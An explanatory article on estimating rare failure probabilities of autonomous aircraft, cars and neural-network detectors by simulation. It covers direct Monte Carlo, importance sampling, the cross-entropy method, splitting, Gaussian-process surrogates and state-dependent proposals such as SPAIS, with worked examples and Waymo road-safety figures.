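# Mykel Kochenderfer's research on estimating rare failure probabilities of autonomous systems

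## Defining a failure probability and counting the simulations it needs

In safety engineering, failure probability estimation means estimating how often a system will violate its safety requirement in operation. Failures of aircraft and driverless cars are usually so rare that engineers cannot wait to count accidents, so they use simulation. Mykel Kochenderfer, an associate professor of aeronautics and astronautics at Stanford University, came to the subject through aircraft collision avoidance. At MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where he worked before joining Stanford's faculty in 2013, he modeled air traffic and did early work that led to ACAS X, an onboard system that detects nearby aircraft and recommends maneuvers to pilots. He now directs the Stanford Intelligent Systems Laboratory (SISL). He wrote the textbook *Algorithms for Validation* (MIT Press, 2026) with Sydney Katz, Anthony Corso and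 Robert Moss. According to Penguin Random House, it covers failure probability estimation, formal methods and runtime monitoring.

In Stanford University's interview *Advancing responsible AI in high-stakes environments* (2025), Kochenderfer described the usual brute-force approach to validation as "running tons and tons of simulations before finding even one failure". To validate a system, engineers need a statistically significant number of failures so that they can identify the distinct ways it fails and estimate how often it will fail. He also acknowledged that simulation can only contribute to a safety case (the structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy), since nobody can guarantee that the model leaves nothing out.

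### Three validation tasks

Testers often treat the aircraft, vehicle or component they are assessing as a black box, which means they run it without using knowledge of its internal workings. They vary the disturbances, which are random inputs from the environment and the sensors, such as position noise or another aircraft's climb rate. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021), a review that Kochenderfer co-wrote, separates three tasks. Falsification means finding any sequence of disturbances that makes the system fail. Most-likely failure analysis means finding the failing sequence that is most probable in operation. Failure probability estimation means estimating the overall probability that the system fails.

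Falsification, most-likely failure analysis and failure probability estimation can give very different results. Suppose a system has one failing run of probability 10^-8 and 10,000 other failing runs of probability 10^-10 each. Falsification stops once it finds any of the 10,001 failing runs. Most-likely failure analysis returns the 10^-8 run. The failure probability is the sum over all the failing runs, about 10^-6, which is about a hundred times the probability of the most likely failure.

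Which task is worth doing depends on the system. Corso, in Stanford HAI's *How AI Is Making Autonomous Vehicles Safer* (2022), recommends falsification for the most risk-averse industries, such as aviation, but points out that a tester can always contrive a pathological situation that makes a car crash on a city street. No braking system can stop a car in time if a pedestrian sprints out two meters ahead of the bumper. Knowing that a car can fail therefore tells us almost nothing, and it is more useful to estimate how often failures happen. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, call this estimate an important step in certifying safety-critical systems. But Corso said that only one of the nine tools in the 2021 survey offered probability estimation.

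### What the number depends on

Four choices fix a failure probability: the system under test, the safety requirement, the disturbance model and the time horizon.

The requirement has to be exact enough for a computer to check. In collision avoidance, a common requirement is that no near mid-air collision occurs. Corso and colleagues define this to mean that the aircraft are never less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same moment. A trajectory, which is the full sequence of states, actions and disturbances in one simulated run, fails if it violates this requirement at any moment. The time horizon, or length of the run, matters because a longer run gives the system more chances to fail.

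The disturbance model is a probability distribution, p, that assigns a likelihood to every sequence of disturbances. Once the system and the simulator are fixed, the disturbances are the only source of chance, and the failure probability μ is

μ = E_p[ 1{the trajectory violates the requirement} ]

The indicator 1{·} equals 1 for a failing run and 0 otherwise, so μ is the probability of a failing run under p. Changing p can change μ even if the aircraft stays the same.

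Experts can write p down from judgment or learn it from data. Kochenderfer's airspace encounter models, from his time at Lincoln Laboratory, were learned from data. An encounter model describes statistically how aircraft move when they come close to each other after the normal arrangements for keeping them apart have failed. Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues (2008) list 427,367 encounters from 134 radar sites, while earlier models used 1,683 encounters from 12 sites or 2,387 from 6. The extra data let the Lincoln team represent more complex and realistic motion than the older models, some of which covered only vertical maneuvers.

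The team turned radar tracks into a distribution using dynamic Bayesian networks, which are graphs of variables in which each variable's probabilities depend on a few others, including values from a moment earlier. The variables included vertical rate and turn rate, and a statistical selection procedure chose the network structure that best represented the correlations in the tracks. Sampling from the finished network produces new encounters that resemble the recorded ones. One network could not cover all traffic, so the *Uncorrelated encounter model of the National Airspace System version 1.0* (2008) deals with general aviation aircraft that fly under visual flight rules and may not be in contact with air traffic control, a particular concern for unmanned aircraft. These models can be used to test new collision avoidance technology, which requires rigorous analysis in encounter simulations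 before anyone deploys it, according to *Airspace Encounter Models for Conventional and Unconventional Aircraft* (Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues, 2009).

### Per encounter, per mile or per hour

Every run from an encounter model begins with two aircraft already close together, so the resulting μ is a probability per encounter and does not measure how often encounters happen. Other simulations yield a probability per landing approach or per mile. A failure probability cannot be interpreted without its unit, and comparing figures in different units is misleading.

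Aviation regulators work in flight hours. The US Federal Aviation Administration, in its advisory circular 25.1309-1B on the design of large airplanes, asks that catastrophic failure conditions have an average probability of the order of 10^-9 per flight hour or less. Suppose that a simulated aircraft fails in 10^-6 of its encounters. Set beside the regulator's figure, that looks a thousand times too high. But if the aircraft meets an encounter only once in a thousand hours (an invented rate), then

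10^-6 failures per encounter × 10^-3 encounters per hour = 10^-9 failures per hour

and the order of magnitude matches. The conversion leans on the encounter rate as heavily as on the simulation: if the true rate is double the assumed one, so is the hourly figure. It also leaves open what counts as a failure. A near mid-air collision is usually not a collision, so an analyst who wants a catastrophe rate needs a further factor for how often one leads to the other.

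### Counting failures in simulation

The simplest way to estimate μ is direct Monte Carlo, which draws N independent runs from the disturbance model and divides the number of failures by N.

μ̂ = (number of failing runs) / N

How large N must be follows from the statistics of coin flips. Each run fails with probability μ, so its indicator has variance μ(1−μ), and the average over N runs has variance μ(1−μ)/N. The square root of that, divided by μ, is the typical relative error of the estimate, √((1−μ)/(μN)). To keep it below a target ε, as Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, set out, the tester needs

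N > (1−μ) / (μ ε²)

When μ is small, this means the tester must see about 1/ε² failures. A relative error of 10% requires 100 failures, and halving the error requires four times as many. The rarer the failures, the more runs it takes to collect them. For μ = 10^-9, Corso and colleagues arrive at 10^11 runs. At one second per run on 1,000 processors, that would take 10^8 seconds, or a little over three years.

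The number of simulations depends heavily on the unit of the estimate. At 10^-6 per encounter, the same precision takes 10^8 runs, which the same processors finish in about 28 hours. The encounter model reduces the number of runs by a factor of a thousand because it skips uneventful flight, but part of the work then shifts to measuring the encounter rate.

Often the tester sees no failures. In an overview of black-box validation, the Stanford AI Lab listed as an open question how confident anyone can be that a system is safe when no failure has been found. Direct Monte Carlo has a textbook answer. The chance of N runs without a failure is (1−μ)^N, and setting that equal to 5% gives μ ≈ 3/N. The tester can then say with 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most about 3/N, because any higher μ would produce N clean runs less than 5% of the time. Supporting a claim of 10^-9 therefore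 takes about three billion clean runs, or about 35 days on the same 1,000 processors. Stanford HAI, introducing a podcast with Kochenderfer, likewise said that validation often requires billions of simulations.

The bound takes thirty-five days instead of three years, but it is less informative than the estimate because it doesn't show how far below the ceiling the true failure probability lies. A system that barely meets the requirement will also usually fail the test. If μ is exactly 10^-9, three billion runs will produce at least one failure 95% of the time. The bound also holds only for independent runs drawn from p. If a falsification algorithm searches for failures and finds none in N attempts, the 3/N bound does not apply, because the algorithm did not draw its runs with their operational probabilities.

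### What road miles can measure

The same arithmetic applies to cars on public roads, with a mile in place of a run. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation compared a driverless fleet with American drivers, who were then involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They calculated that the fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. This is the distance N at which 3/N equals the human rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover it. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% at 95% confidence (roughly the 10% relative error used above) would take 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths expected over that distance.

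In 2016, Kalra and Paddock used those distances to argue that road testing alone could not establish whether autonomous vehicles were safe. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has since driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, through June 2026. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) reported the figures in September, when the company first expressed its record as a number of crashes avoided. The fleet has nearly reached the smaller of Kalra and Paddock's distances, and for some outcomes it has driven well over the distance the statistics require.

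| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Approximate number of Waymo crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 180 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 |
| Serious injury or worse | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 |

The last column is calculated from the published rates and mileage, and the 1/ε² rule roughly estimates the relative error in each rate. With about 180 injury crashes, the error in the injury rate is 7 or 8%. With three serious crashes, the error in that rate is nearly 60%. The comparison with human drivers still holds, because showing that one rate is much lower than another takes far less data than measuring it precisely. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 58 serious crashes, and chance alone could not plausibly explain having only 3.

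The human benchmark is the weaker part of this evidence. Waymo adjusts it for where its cars drive and, for injuries, for crashes that people never report to the police. But the comparison covers only surface streets, in cities that see little snow. Waymo also chose the method, although it published the data. In an independent study, TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), Waymo also had a lower crash rate, with 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles.

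Waymo does not report fatal crashes as a separate category because it has not yet driven enough miles to detect a significant difference. At Kalra and Paddock's national rate, human drivers would have produced about three deaths over the same distance, which is too few to support much of a conclusion. The 275-million-mile requirement also assumes no deaths, and a single death raises it to about 435 million miles.

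Another problem with adding up miles is that the car keeps changing. The 3/N bound assumes N trials of one system with one μ. Waymo pools its driverless miles across software and hardware releases, arguing that splitting them would reduce statistical power, and notes that recent miles make up most of the total. Pooling is reasonable for estimating how the service as a whole has affected crash rates, but less helpful for deciding whether next month's release is safe. In the podcast episode *Limitations of Robotaxi Safety Claims with Phil Koopman* (2026), two of the main objections to robotaxi safety studies are that they neglect software changes and that empty cars have no occupants to injure. The second objection seems weaker, since Waymo's airbags fire whether or not anyone is aboard, and the reduction in airbag crashes is about as large as the reduction in injuries.

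The software objection is harder to answer from road data. If a new release has driven 20 million miles with no deaths, that record by itself shows only that the release causes at most 15 deaths per 100 million miles, about fourteen times Kalra and Paddock's human rate. Earlier miles surely count for something if the new release resembles the old one, but engineers have to judge how much, and the formula can't tell them. Waymo approves new releases by evaluating each candidate against acceptance criteria before deployment, not by relying on its crash record. Developers can repeat an entire simulated test for every release if the test doesn't take too much computation. The usual way to reduce the computation is importance sampling, which draws runs from a distribution that fails more often and then reweights them to recover μ.

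## Importance sampling, the cross-entropy method and surrogate models for systems with few inputs

Call the distribution that importance sampling draws from the proposal distribution, q, and let x stand for all the disturbances in one run. Then

μ = E_p[ 1{x fails} ] = E_q[ (p(x)/q(x)) · 1{x fails} ]

because averaging over q multiplies by q(x) and the ratio divides by it again. The estimate from N runs drawn from q is

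μ̂ = (1/N) Σ (p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)) · 1{xᵢ fails}

Importance sampling weights each failure by p/q, where p is the distribution in operation and q is the proposal distribution. If the proposal makes a failure fifty times as common as it is in operation, each occurrence counts as 1/50. Direct Monte Carlo is the special case q = p, where every failure counts as 1.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over many repetitions of the whole test, as long as q can produce every failing run that p can. Sherry, Shortle and colleagues (2023) give a simple example from parallel runways in *Review of Current State of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning and Other Advanced Techniques*, a technical report for the Federal Aviation Administration. The analyst starts every simulation with one aircraft already veering into the neighboring approach path, then multiplies the resulting collision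 rate by the historical probability of such a blunder. That probability is the importance weight, and it is the same for every run. Because the proposal contains only blunders, the estimate omits any collisions that begin in another way, no matter how many simulations the analyst runs.

The ideal proposal is the failure distribution, q*(x) = 1{x fails} p(x)/μ, which produces only failing runs, in the same relative frequencies as in operation. Every run then has weight μ, so a single run would give μ exactly. But computing q* requires knowing μ, so practical methods look for a q that resembles it.

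### A worked example

Suppose a system has one disturbance x, with a standard normal distribution, and fails when x > 4. The true failure probability is about 3.17×10^-5, and direct Monte Carlo needs about 3.2 million runs for a relative error of 10%. For a proposal q, the requirement becomes

N > ( E_q[ (p/q)² · 1{x fails} ] / μ² − 1 ) / ε²

Take q to be a normal distribution with the same spread, centered at 4. The weight is then e^(8−4x), the expectation works out at about 5.5 μ², and N is about 450. Moving the center gives very different results:

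| Center of the proposal | Share of runs that fail | Runs for 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (direct Monte Carlo) | 0.003% | 3.2 million |
| 2 | 2.3% | 5,300 |
| 4 | 50% | 450 |
| 6 | 97.7% | 3,200 |
| 9 | over 99.99% | 92 million |

With the proposal centered at 9, almost every run fails, but the method is nearly thirty times worse than direct Monte Carlo. About 99% of the failure probability lies between 4 and 5, and this proposal samples that range only about three times in 100,000 runs, as rarely as direct Monte Carlo does. A test of a few thousand runs would usually miss the range and return an estimate that is far too low. Sherry and colleagues also warn that favoring the rare event too heavily can increase the variance. A high failure count is therefore poor evidence that a proposal is good, because the proposal has to produce the likely failures.

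### The cross-entropy method

With a real simulator, unlike in the example, it isn't obvious where to put the proposal, and the cross-entropy method searches for a good place in stages. The tester chooses a family of distributions q(x; θ), such as normal distributions with an adjustable mean, and looks for the θ that brings q closest to q*. Kroese, Rubinstein and Glynn, in *The Cross-Entropy Method for Estimation*, describe the method as adaptive importance sampling that measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(q*(x)/q(x; θ)) over runs drawn from q*. The tester also needs a measure of how close each run came to failing. In collision avoidance this is commonly the miss distance, the smallest distance between the aircraft during the run.

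1. Draw a batch of runs from the current proposal, which at the start is p or something close to it.
2. Rank the runs by how close they came to failure.
3. Set an intermediate threshold so that a chosen fraction ρ of the runs lies beyond it. If that threshold is already past the real failure threshold, use the real one.
4. Refit θ to the runs beyond the threshold, weighting each run by p/q.
5. Repeat until the intermediate threshold reaches the real one. Then draw a fresh batch from the final proposal and compute μ̂.

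An early batch may contain no failures to fit, so the intermediate thresholds let the method start by fitting the runs that came closest to failure. Without the weights in step 4, the fit would follow the runs that the current proposal makes likely rather than the failures as they occur in operation.

In the normal example, step 4 amounts to a weighted average. With ρ = 10% and large batches, the first threshold is 1.28 and the proposal's mean moves from 0 to 1.76. The second threshold is 3.04 and the mean moves to 3.32. The third would be 4.60, so the tester uses 4 instead, and the mean moves to its final value of 4.23. An estimate with 10% error from this proposal again takes about 450 runs. With the three earlier batches of 1,000 runs, the total is 3,450, about nine hundred times fewer than direct Monte Carlo needs.

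### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting also uses intermediate thresholds, but without fitting a proposal distribution. It writes the failure probability as a product of larger probabilities: the chance of passing the first threshold, times the chance of passing the second given the first, and so on. In the normal example, intermediate thresholds that each let through 10% give 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.317. According to the survey by Corso and colleagues, the algorithm keeps the runs that came closest to failure at each level, copies them until the batch is full again, and randomly perturbs the copies to spread them out. Mishra, Maskell and colleagues (2016) used a method of this kind in *Efficient estimation of probability of conflict between air traffic using Subset Simulation* and cut the number of samples by one or more orders of magnitude.

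The right method depends on how the system fails. Sherry and colleagues recommend splitting when a system drifts into danger through many small steps, and think importance sampling may be better when one large event, such as the runway blunder, causes most of the failures. Splitting also needs a good measure of how close the system is to failure, and distance alone can be misleading. Two aircraft a mile apart are in much more danger if they are flying toward each other than away from each other.

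### Aircraft and cars

Kochenderfer worked on both kinds of importance sampling for aircraft. In 2010, he, Chryssanthacopoulos and Williams studied proposals in which the distribution of the next disturbance depends on the current state of the simulation. In 2016, he and Kim used the cross-entropy method to estimate failure probabilities for collision avoidance systems. According to Corso and colleagues, such studies usually choose the proposal from the natural exponential families, which include the normal, exponential and gamma distributions, because the refit in step 4 then has an exact formula. Such studies also typically set ρ between 1% and 20%. The survey does not report how many samples importance sampling saved in either aircraft study.

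A driving study by another group, *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018), reports fuller numerical results. It simulated six vehicles on about two kilometers of Interstate 80 in California. One vehicle ran the driving system under test, and neural networks that imitate recorded human drivers controlled the other five. The disturbances were the vehicles' starting positions, angles and speeds, and 404 weights in the network that drove the other cars. A run counted as dangerous if the time to collision ever fell below a threshold.

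The learned proposal boxed in the test vehicle with other cars and sped up the ones behind it by 20%. It produced 3 to 10 times as many dangerous runs as direct Monte Carlo and cut the variance of the estimate by a factor of 2 to 16, depending on the threshold. With a factor of 16, the same precision takes a sixteenth of the runs. This reduction is useful but much smaller than the factor of 7,000 that a well-placed proposal achieves in the normal example.

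The factor also leaves out the simulations used to learn the proposal. O'Kelly and colleagues ran 100 rounds of 5,000 simulations to learn it and then 100,000 more for the estimate. Using all 600,000 runs for direct Monte Carlo would have cut its variance by a factor of six compared with 100,000 runs, so the cross-entropy method is more efficient only at thresholds where it reduces variance by more than that. The trade-off was more favorable in their main experiment, on a camera-based driving system whose simulations were about 15 times slower. They reused the value of ρ they had already tuned and used only 20,000 runs for learning and 50,000 for estimation. At the rarest threshold, they reported a standard error of 1.82×10^-5, against 4.60×10^-5 for direct Monte Carlo with 50,000 runs. The cross-entropy method's variance was therefore about 6.4 times lower, with 1.4 times as many runs in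 total.

There is some evidence that the proposal missed some of the failures. O'Kelly and colleagues also ran 1.3 million direct simulations of the system without a camera as a reference, and the cross-entropy estimate was below the reference at three of the four thresholds they tabulated. At one of them it was 1.08×10^-3 against 1.33×10^-3, a gap of about two and a half standard errors. All four estimates come from the same 100,000 runs, so this is weaker evidence than it looks. Chance may explain the pattern, but a proposal that rarely samples some of the failures would also produce it.

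The gains were probably modest in large part because there are about 500 inputs. The importance weight of a run is a product with one factor for each independent input, so small mismatches multiply. Suppose a proposal shifts each of 500 standard normal inputs by a tenth of a standard deviation. The logarithm of the weight then has a standard deviation of about 2.2, so a run whose log weight is one standard deviation above the median counts about nine times as much as a run at the median, and a few runs can dominate the estimate. Chan and Kroese report in *Improved Cross-Entropy Method for Estimation* that this degeneracy makes cross-entropy estimates unreliable in some high-dimensional problems, and they propose a variant to avoid it. O'Kelly and colleagues dealt with it by letting the proposal move the average of each of the 404 network weights by at most 0.01. This limit keeps the importance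 weights stable but also prevents the proposal from getting very close to q*.

The choice of distribution family is another limit. A normal distribution has one peak, but the failure distribution may have several, or a shape that no standard family matches. Kochenderfer's more recent work looks at more flexible proposal distributions. *Enhanced Importance Sampling Through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, uses normalizing flows, neural networks that turn a simple distribution into a complicated one by reversible steps.

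### When the simulator returns only pass or fail

The cross-entropy method and splitting both rank runs by how close they came to failure. Some systems don't allow this ranking, such as an image detector that reports only whether it found the runway. If each simulation is also slow, running many thousands of them is impractical. Moss and colleagues introduced Bayesian safety validation for this situation. It uses a small number of tests of the system itself to build a surrogate, a fast statistical model of which inputs fail, and then computes the failure probability from the surrogate.

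The surrogate is a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. After some tests, it gives a prediction f̂(x) for every untested input and a standard deviation σ̂(x) for the prediction's uncertainty. Moss and colleagues let the correlation between two inputs fall off exponentially with the distance between them, so a test gives information about nearby inputs and almost none about distant ones. A logistic curve maps the predictions to the range from 0 to 1, so f̂(x) can be read as a probability of failure. The predicted boundary between passing and failing is where f̂(x) = 0.5.

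In each iteration t the method chooses three new tests, one by each of these rules, runs them on the real system and refits the surrogate:

- Uncertainty exploration picks the input with the largest σ̂(x) · p(x)^(1/αt), where α is a constant. Early on this favors uncertain inputs that are likely in operation. As t grows the exponent shrinks toward zero, the influence of p fades, and the search spreads to unlikely inputs.
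- Boundary refinement picks the input with the largest ( f̂(x)(1 − f̂(x)) + λσ̂(x) ) · p(x)^(1/αt). The product f̂(1 − f̂) peaks at the predicted boundary, and λ, set to 0.1, adds a little credit for uncertainty.
- Failure-region sampling draws an input at random from p, restricted to the region where f̂(x) + λσ̂(x) is at least 0.5. This is the surrogate's approximation to the ideal proposal q*.

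Moss and colleagues tested each rule separately on an artificial problem with two square failure regions, one less likely than the other, using 90 runs per test. Boundary refinement alone gave an estimate that was off by 94%, because it tends to stay at the edge of one region and miss the other. Failure-region sampling alone was off by 22%. Exploration alone was off by 4.4%, not much worse than the 3.6% for all three rules together, and with five repetitions that difference may be noise. But exploration alone found far fewer failures (4% of its runs failed, against 30% for the full method), which matters to an engineer who wants to fix the system as well as measure it.

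For a deterministic system with two inputs, the final estimate uses a grid of 500 by 500 points:

μ̂ = Σ p(xᵢ) · 1{f̂(xᵢ) ≥ 0.5} / Σ p(xᵢ)

This sum gives the failure probability of the surrogate. It uses no simulator runs, only the surrogate's classifications of 250,000 points, which take almost no computation. The usual guarantee therefore applies only to the surrogate. A finer grid reduces the error in the sum, but only more tests of the real system can help correct a failure region that the surrogate has wrong or find one it has missed. For systems where the same input sometimes passes and sometimes fails, Moss and colleagues use the observed outcomes instead, with importance weights normalized to sum to one.

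On three artificial problems with known answers, the estimate converged within 1,000 runs, and in closer to 100 on two of them. Direct Monte Carlo produced no estimate on one of the three, even with 252,500 runs. Much of the gain comes from how the tests are chosen. On that problem, Moss and colleagues fitted the same surrogate to 999 points spread over the input space by standard methods, such as a regular grid, and got errors of 26 to 58%. Choosing points by the three rules gave an error of 0.7%.

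### The runway detector

The main case study was a neural network that detects the runway in images from an aircraft's forward camera, so that the aircraft can estimate its position while landing. Xwing, which built the network, was developing an autonomous cargo aircraft and using the analysis to supplement its certification work with the FAA. The images came from the flight simulator X-Plane, and each had two inputs, the glide slope angle (1 to 7 degrees) and the distance to the runway (0.1 to 4 nautical miles). The disturbance model gave the angle a normal distribution centered on 3 degrees with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees, and put more weight on short distances. A failure was an image in which the network missed the runway.

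In 999 runs, the method found 571 failures in several separate regions. Direct Monte Carlo would have found about 6 in the same number of runs. The estimated failure probability was 5.8×10^-3, and the estimate settled after just over 400 runs.

A failure with that probability is not very rare. Direct Monte Carlo would need about 17,000 runs to estimate it to within 10%, which is inconvenient with a slow image simulator but feasible. The surrogate method therefore needs roughly a fortieth as many runs if its estimate is equally accurate, but nobody knows whether it is, because the true probability is unknown. The estimate could be wrong if the surrogate missed a failure region. The best reason to trust it is indirect. Moss and colleagues designed the artificial problem, on which the error was 0.7%, to resemble the failure region they had seen in the detector. Running the 17,000 direct simulations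 would have settled the question for this system, but unfortunately the study doesn't include them.

The estimate of 5.8×10^-3 is the probability of failure per image, for images drawn from the assumed distribution of angles and distances. It is not the probability of a failed landing, because a landing aircraft takes many images in succession, and a network that fails to detect the runway in one may detect it in the next. Moss and colleagues suggest learning the distribution from recorded flights to get a more realistic estimate.

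The method needs more computation as the number of tests and inputs grows. Fitting a Gaussian process to n tests means inverting an n-by-n matrix, which takes time proportional to n³, so ten times as many tests take a thousand times as long to fit. The grid grows even faster with the number of inputs. With 500 values per input, three inputs need 125 million points and ten need about 10^27. Moss and colleagues propose adding roll angle, time of day and weather, and suggest replacing the grid with adaptive importance sampling. That may well make a handful of extra inputs manageable, but a simulated encounter that draws two new disturbances every second for fifty seconds has a hundred inputs.

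## Estimating failure probability over long sequences of decisions

A tester simulating a car's approach to a crosswalk might vary five disturbances, such as the pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's view of the pedestrian, at each of 100 time steps, giving each run 500 inputs. A proposal distribution over the whole trajectory has to describe all of these inputs jointly, and even a single normal distribution would need 500 means and 125,250 variances and covariances. The tester has to fit these numbers to the few runs that came closest to failure, and a handful of runs may carry most of the importance weight.

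In *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals*, Kruse, Schlichting and Kochenderfer (2025) simulated an F-16 fighter whose automatic system pulls it out of a dive while its roll and pitch sensors drift. The simulation had 202 random inputs and a failure probability of 6.11×10^-4. With mixtures of eight normal distributions as the proposal, the cross-entropy method underestimated this probability by about 99.9%. The fitted proposals produced stalls but no collisions with the ground. Simpler mixtures, in which the inputs of each component vary together along only eight directions, produced both kinds of failure but still underestimated the probability by 49% on average.

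The same simpler mixtures had an average error of less than 1% on a vibrating mechanical system with 200 inputs. A whole-trajectory proposal can therefore work even with many inputs. It probably does when the failures have a simple enough shape, but a tester usually can't know in advance whether they do.

### Choosing each disturbance from the current state

The alternative is a state-dependent proposal, q(x|s), a distribution over the next disturbances x given the current state s of the simulation. At the crosswalk, it has to cover only five disturbances at a time, given the positions and speeds of the car and pedestrian. Kochenderfer's 2010 aircraft study with Chryssanthacopoulos and Williams used such proposals, but it relied on dynamic programming, which is practical only for a small number of discrete states.

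The importance weight becomes simpler too. Let P(s′|s,x) stand for everything that the sensors, the system under test and the simulator do between one state and the next. The probability of a trajectory τ under the disturbance model and under the proposal is

p(τ) = p(s₁) · Π p(xₜ|sₜ) · P(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,xₜ)

q(τ) = p(s₁) · Π q(xₜ|sₜ) · P(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,xₜ)

The starting state and every factor P cancel in the ratio, which leaves

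w(τ) = Π p(xₜ|sₜ) / q(xₜ|sₜ)

The system can stay a black box because the tester never has to calculate P. The tester only needs to observe the simulator's state at each step.

Corso and colleagues give the ideal proposal for a simulation in which the state and the disturbance together determine the next state, s′. If F(s) is the probability of eventually failing from state s, the ideal is

q*(x|s) = p(x|s) · F(s′) / F(s)

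If a gust of wind raises the chance of failure from 10^-4 to 10^-3, the ideal proposal samples the gust ten times as often as it occurs in operation, and the weight for that step is 1/10. The weight of a whole failing run is the product of the ratios F(sₜ)/F(sₜ₊₁), where F(s) is the probability of failure from state s. The intermediate terms cancel and F equals 1 at the failure, so the product is F(s₁). When the starting state is fixed, F(s₁) is the overall failure probability μ, so every failing run has the same weight.

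F is not known beforehand, since F(s₁) is the probability the tester is trying to estimate, so practical methods learn an approximation to q*. Its errors still multiply from step to step. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) also describes this problem for language models. A state-dependent proposal has an advantage here because it can stay close to the disturbance model at most steps and depart from it only in states where doing so matters.

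Policy gradient adaptive importance sampling (PG-AIS), which Corso and colleagues introduced in 2022, learns q(x|s) by reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training. Like the cross-entropy method, it raises an intermediate failure threshold. It adjusts a neural network to make the disturbances in the weighted failing runs more likely. Corso and colleagues tested it on a controlled pendulum that random torques can tip left or right. With 50,000 runs, a single proposal tended to learn failures in only one direction, and the average error was 51%. Using two proposals, each trained on the runs it fit best, reduced the error to 10%. In early experiments, PG-AIS failed with many disturbances per step.

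### SPAIS

In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024), Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer changed how the proposal is trained. Their algorithm, SPAIS (State-dependent Proposal Adaptive Importance Sampling), keeps a set of trajectories and gradually moves it toward the failure distribution. The proposal at each state is a normal distribution, and two small neural networks compute its mean and covariance.

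1. Train q(x|s) to match the disturbance model, then draw an initial set of N trajectories.
2. Draw N new trajectories from the current proposal. Store the importance weight of each one and how close it came to failure.
3. Pair each new trajectory with one in the set, and accept or reject it as a replacement.
4. Refit the proposal to the updated set.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, then compute μ̂ from all the stored runs.

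Step 3 needs a way to compare two safe trajectories. Under the true failure distribution every safe run has probability zero, so a set made up of safe runs would have nothing to guide it. SPAIS therefore replaces the pass-or-fail indicator with a smooth curve during learning. If f measures how close a run came to failure and γ is the failure threshold, the run counts as

1 / (1 + e^(−(f−γ)/β))

A run well past the threshold counts as almost 1, and a run exactly at the threshold counts as 0.5. With β = 0.01, the value used in all the tests, a run that falls short by 0.01 counts as 0.27 and one that falls short by 0.1 counts as about 0.00005. The ratio between even small values shows which run came closer, and here the first run counts nearly 6,000 times as much as the second.

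The algorithm multiplies this credit by p/q to get a smoothed weight w̃ for each trajectory. It then applies a standard technique, independent Metropolis–Hastings, which accepts the new trajectory with probability min(1, w̃_new/w̃_old). A new trajectory with a quarter of the old one's weight therefore replaces it a quarter of the time. If the proposal stayed fixed, repeating this step would eventually make the set resemble a sample from the smoothed failure distribution.

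Because the accept-or-reject step has already taken the weights into account, the refit can treat all N trajectories equally. It adjusts the networks by gradient descent to reduce

−(1/N) Σ Σ log q(xₜ|sₜ)

where the sums run over trajectories and time steps. In the cross-entropy method and PG-AIS, by contrast, the refit multiplies each run by its importance weight, so one run with a huge weight can pull the whole proposal toward itself.

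The final estimate uses the exact definition of failure, so the smoothing affects how the proposal is trained but not what counts as a failure. It averages the weighted failures from every batch, weighting each run according to the proposal that produced it. The simulations used for learning are therefore part of the budget, unlike the 500,000 extra learning runs in the highway study by O'Kelly and colleagues. Keeping the early batches carries a small risk because their proposal is close to the disturbance model. A failure there has a weight near 1, so in a test of 50,000 runs it adds about 1/50,000, or 2×10^-5, to the estimate. If μ is itself 2×10^-5, one chance failure in an early batch roughly doubles the estimate.

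### Four tests

Delecki and colleagues tested SPAIS on the following systems:

- The pendulum fails if it tips more than 45 degrees from vertical under random torques.
- At the crosswalk, a car controlled by a standard car-following rule fails if it hits the pedestrian.
- In aircraft collision avoidance, a system recommends climbs or descents, and the disturbance is the vertical rate of an intruding aircraft. The system knows the intruder's position perfectly.
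- The F-16 starts at 578 feet, pitched down and rolled, with errors in its measured orientation and angular velocity.

Each of the four methods had ten trials of 50,000 runs. The table shows the average and spread of the estimates' relative error over the trials. The cross-entropy version also picked disturbances step by step, but from a distribution that did not depend on the state.

| Test | Direct Monte Carlo | Cross-entropy | PG-AIS | SPAIS |
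|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −39 ± 99% | −54 ± 5% | −41 ± 28% | −4 ± 6% |
| Crosswalk | +15 ± 36% | −22 ± 11% | −26 ± 55% | −2 ± 13% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | +30 ± 55% | −18 ± 50% | −91 ± 10% | −5 ± 27% |
| F-16 ground avoidance | +39 ± 88% | +63 ± 175% | −91 ± 45% | +6 ± 10% |

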